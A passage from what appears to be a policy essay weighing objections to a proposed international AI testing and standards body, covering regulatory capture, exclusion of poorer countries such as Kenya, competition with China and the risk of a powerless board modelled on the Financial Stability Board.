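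Supporters can answer that self-interest does not make a standard wrong, and that governments can design the body to resist capture. They can pay for it themselves, reserve a majority of votes for public officials and apply the strictest duties only to the most capable models. Expertise is harder to secure, because testers borrowed from OpenAI or Google will tend to see problems as those companies do. Britain's institute shows that a government can hire good people itself, so this objection is a reason to fund public testing properly before giving a new body any power.

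*Richer countries would make rules for poorer ones.* The victims in the hospital case are Kenyan, but Kenya would have no vote in a G7 body and might never get access to the models that could help defend it. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said at the November summit that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. Participants also wanted developing countries to have stronger institutions for responding to AI risks.

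The usual reply is that a small group can start faster and admit others later. The FSB's history partly supports this, since it grew from a G7 initiative into a body with members from 24 countries and jurisdictions. But its main expansion took a worldwide financial crisis, and most countries still deal with it only through regional groups. A new AI body could do better at little cost by giving every country a right to receive incident warnings, even those without a vote on standards. Computing power and trained staff would cost much more, so the countries that want others to accept their rules should answer the summit's request for shared regional pools.

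*Careful countries would lose their lead.* If American developers waited for inspectors while Chinese ones did not, the most capable models might soon come from companies outside the agreement. Aidan Gomez of Cohere expressed this concern after the Évian lunch, saying that a democracy needed to hold second place in AI behind the United States, "and that's not true today".

This objection applies fully to a long pause by one side, but much less to testing or warnings. A few weeks of tests is a short delay for a developer that spends years building models, and telling Kenya about an attack gives a rival almost no advantage. Stricter limits need verification, so that each side can see that the other is complying. The tools for that are incomplete, and an inspector allowed into a data centre might learn things that help a competitor. Governments could begin with rules worth following even if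 a rival does not, and postpone limits that depend on a rival's compliance until they can check it.

*A weak institution may be worse than none.* A board with a respectable name but no powers could let ministers claim that they had dealt with the problem. Brookings gives a similar warning about purely technical standards, which it thinks would give governments "cover to appear to be doing something". This criticism applies most to Canada's plan, because it copies the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which has no legal powers. The defence is that the FSB's members had such powers at home. If governments joining a technology stability board first gave their own regulators the right to demand tests and delay releases, the board could coordinate how those regulators used their powers.
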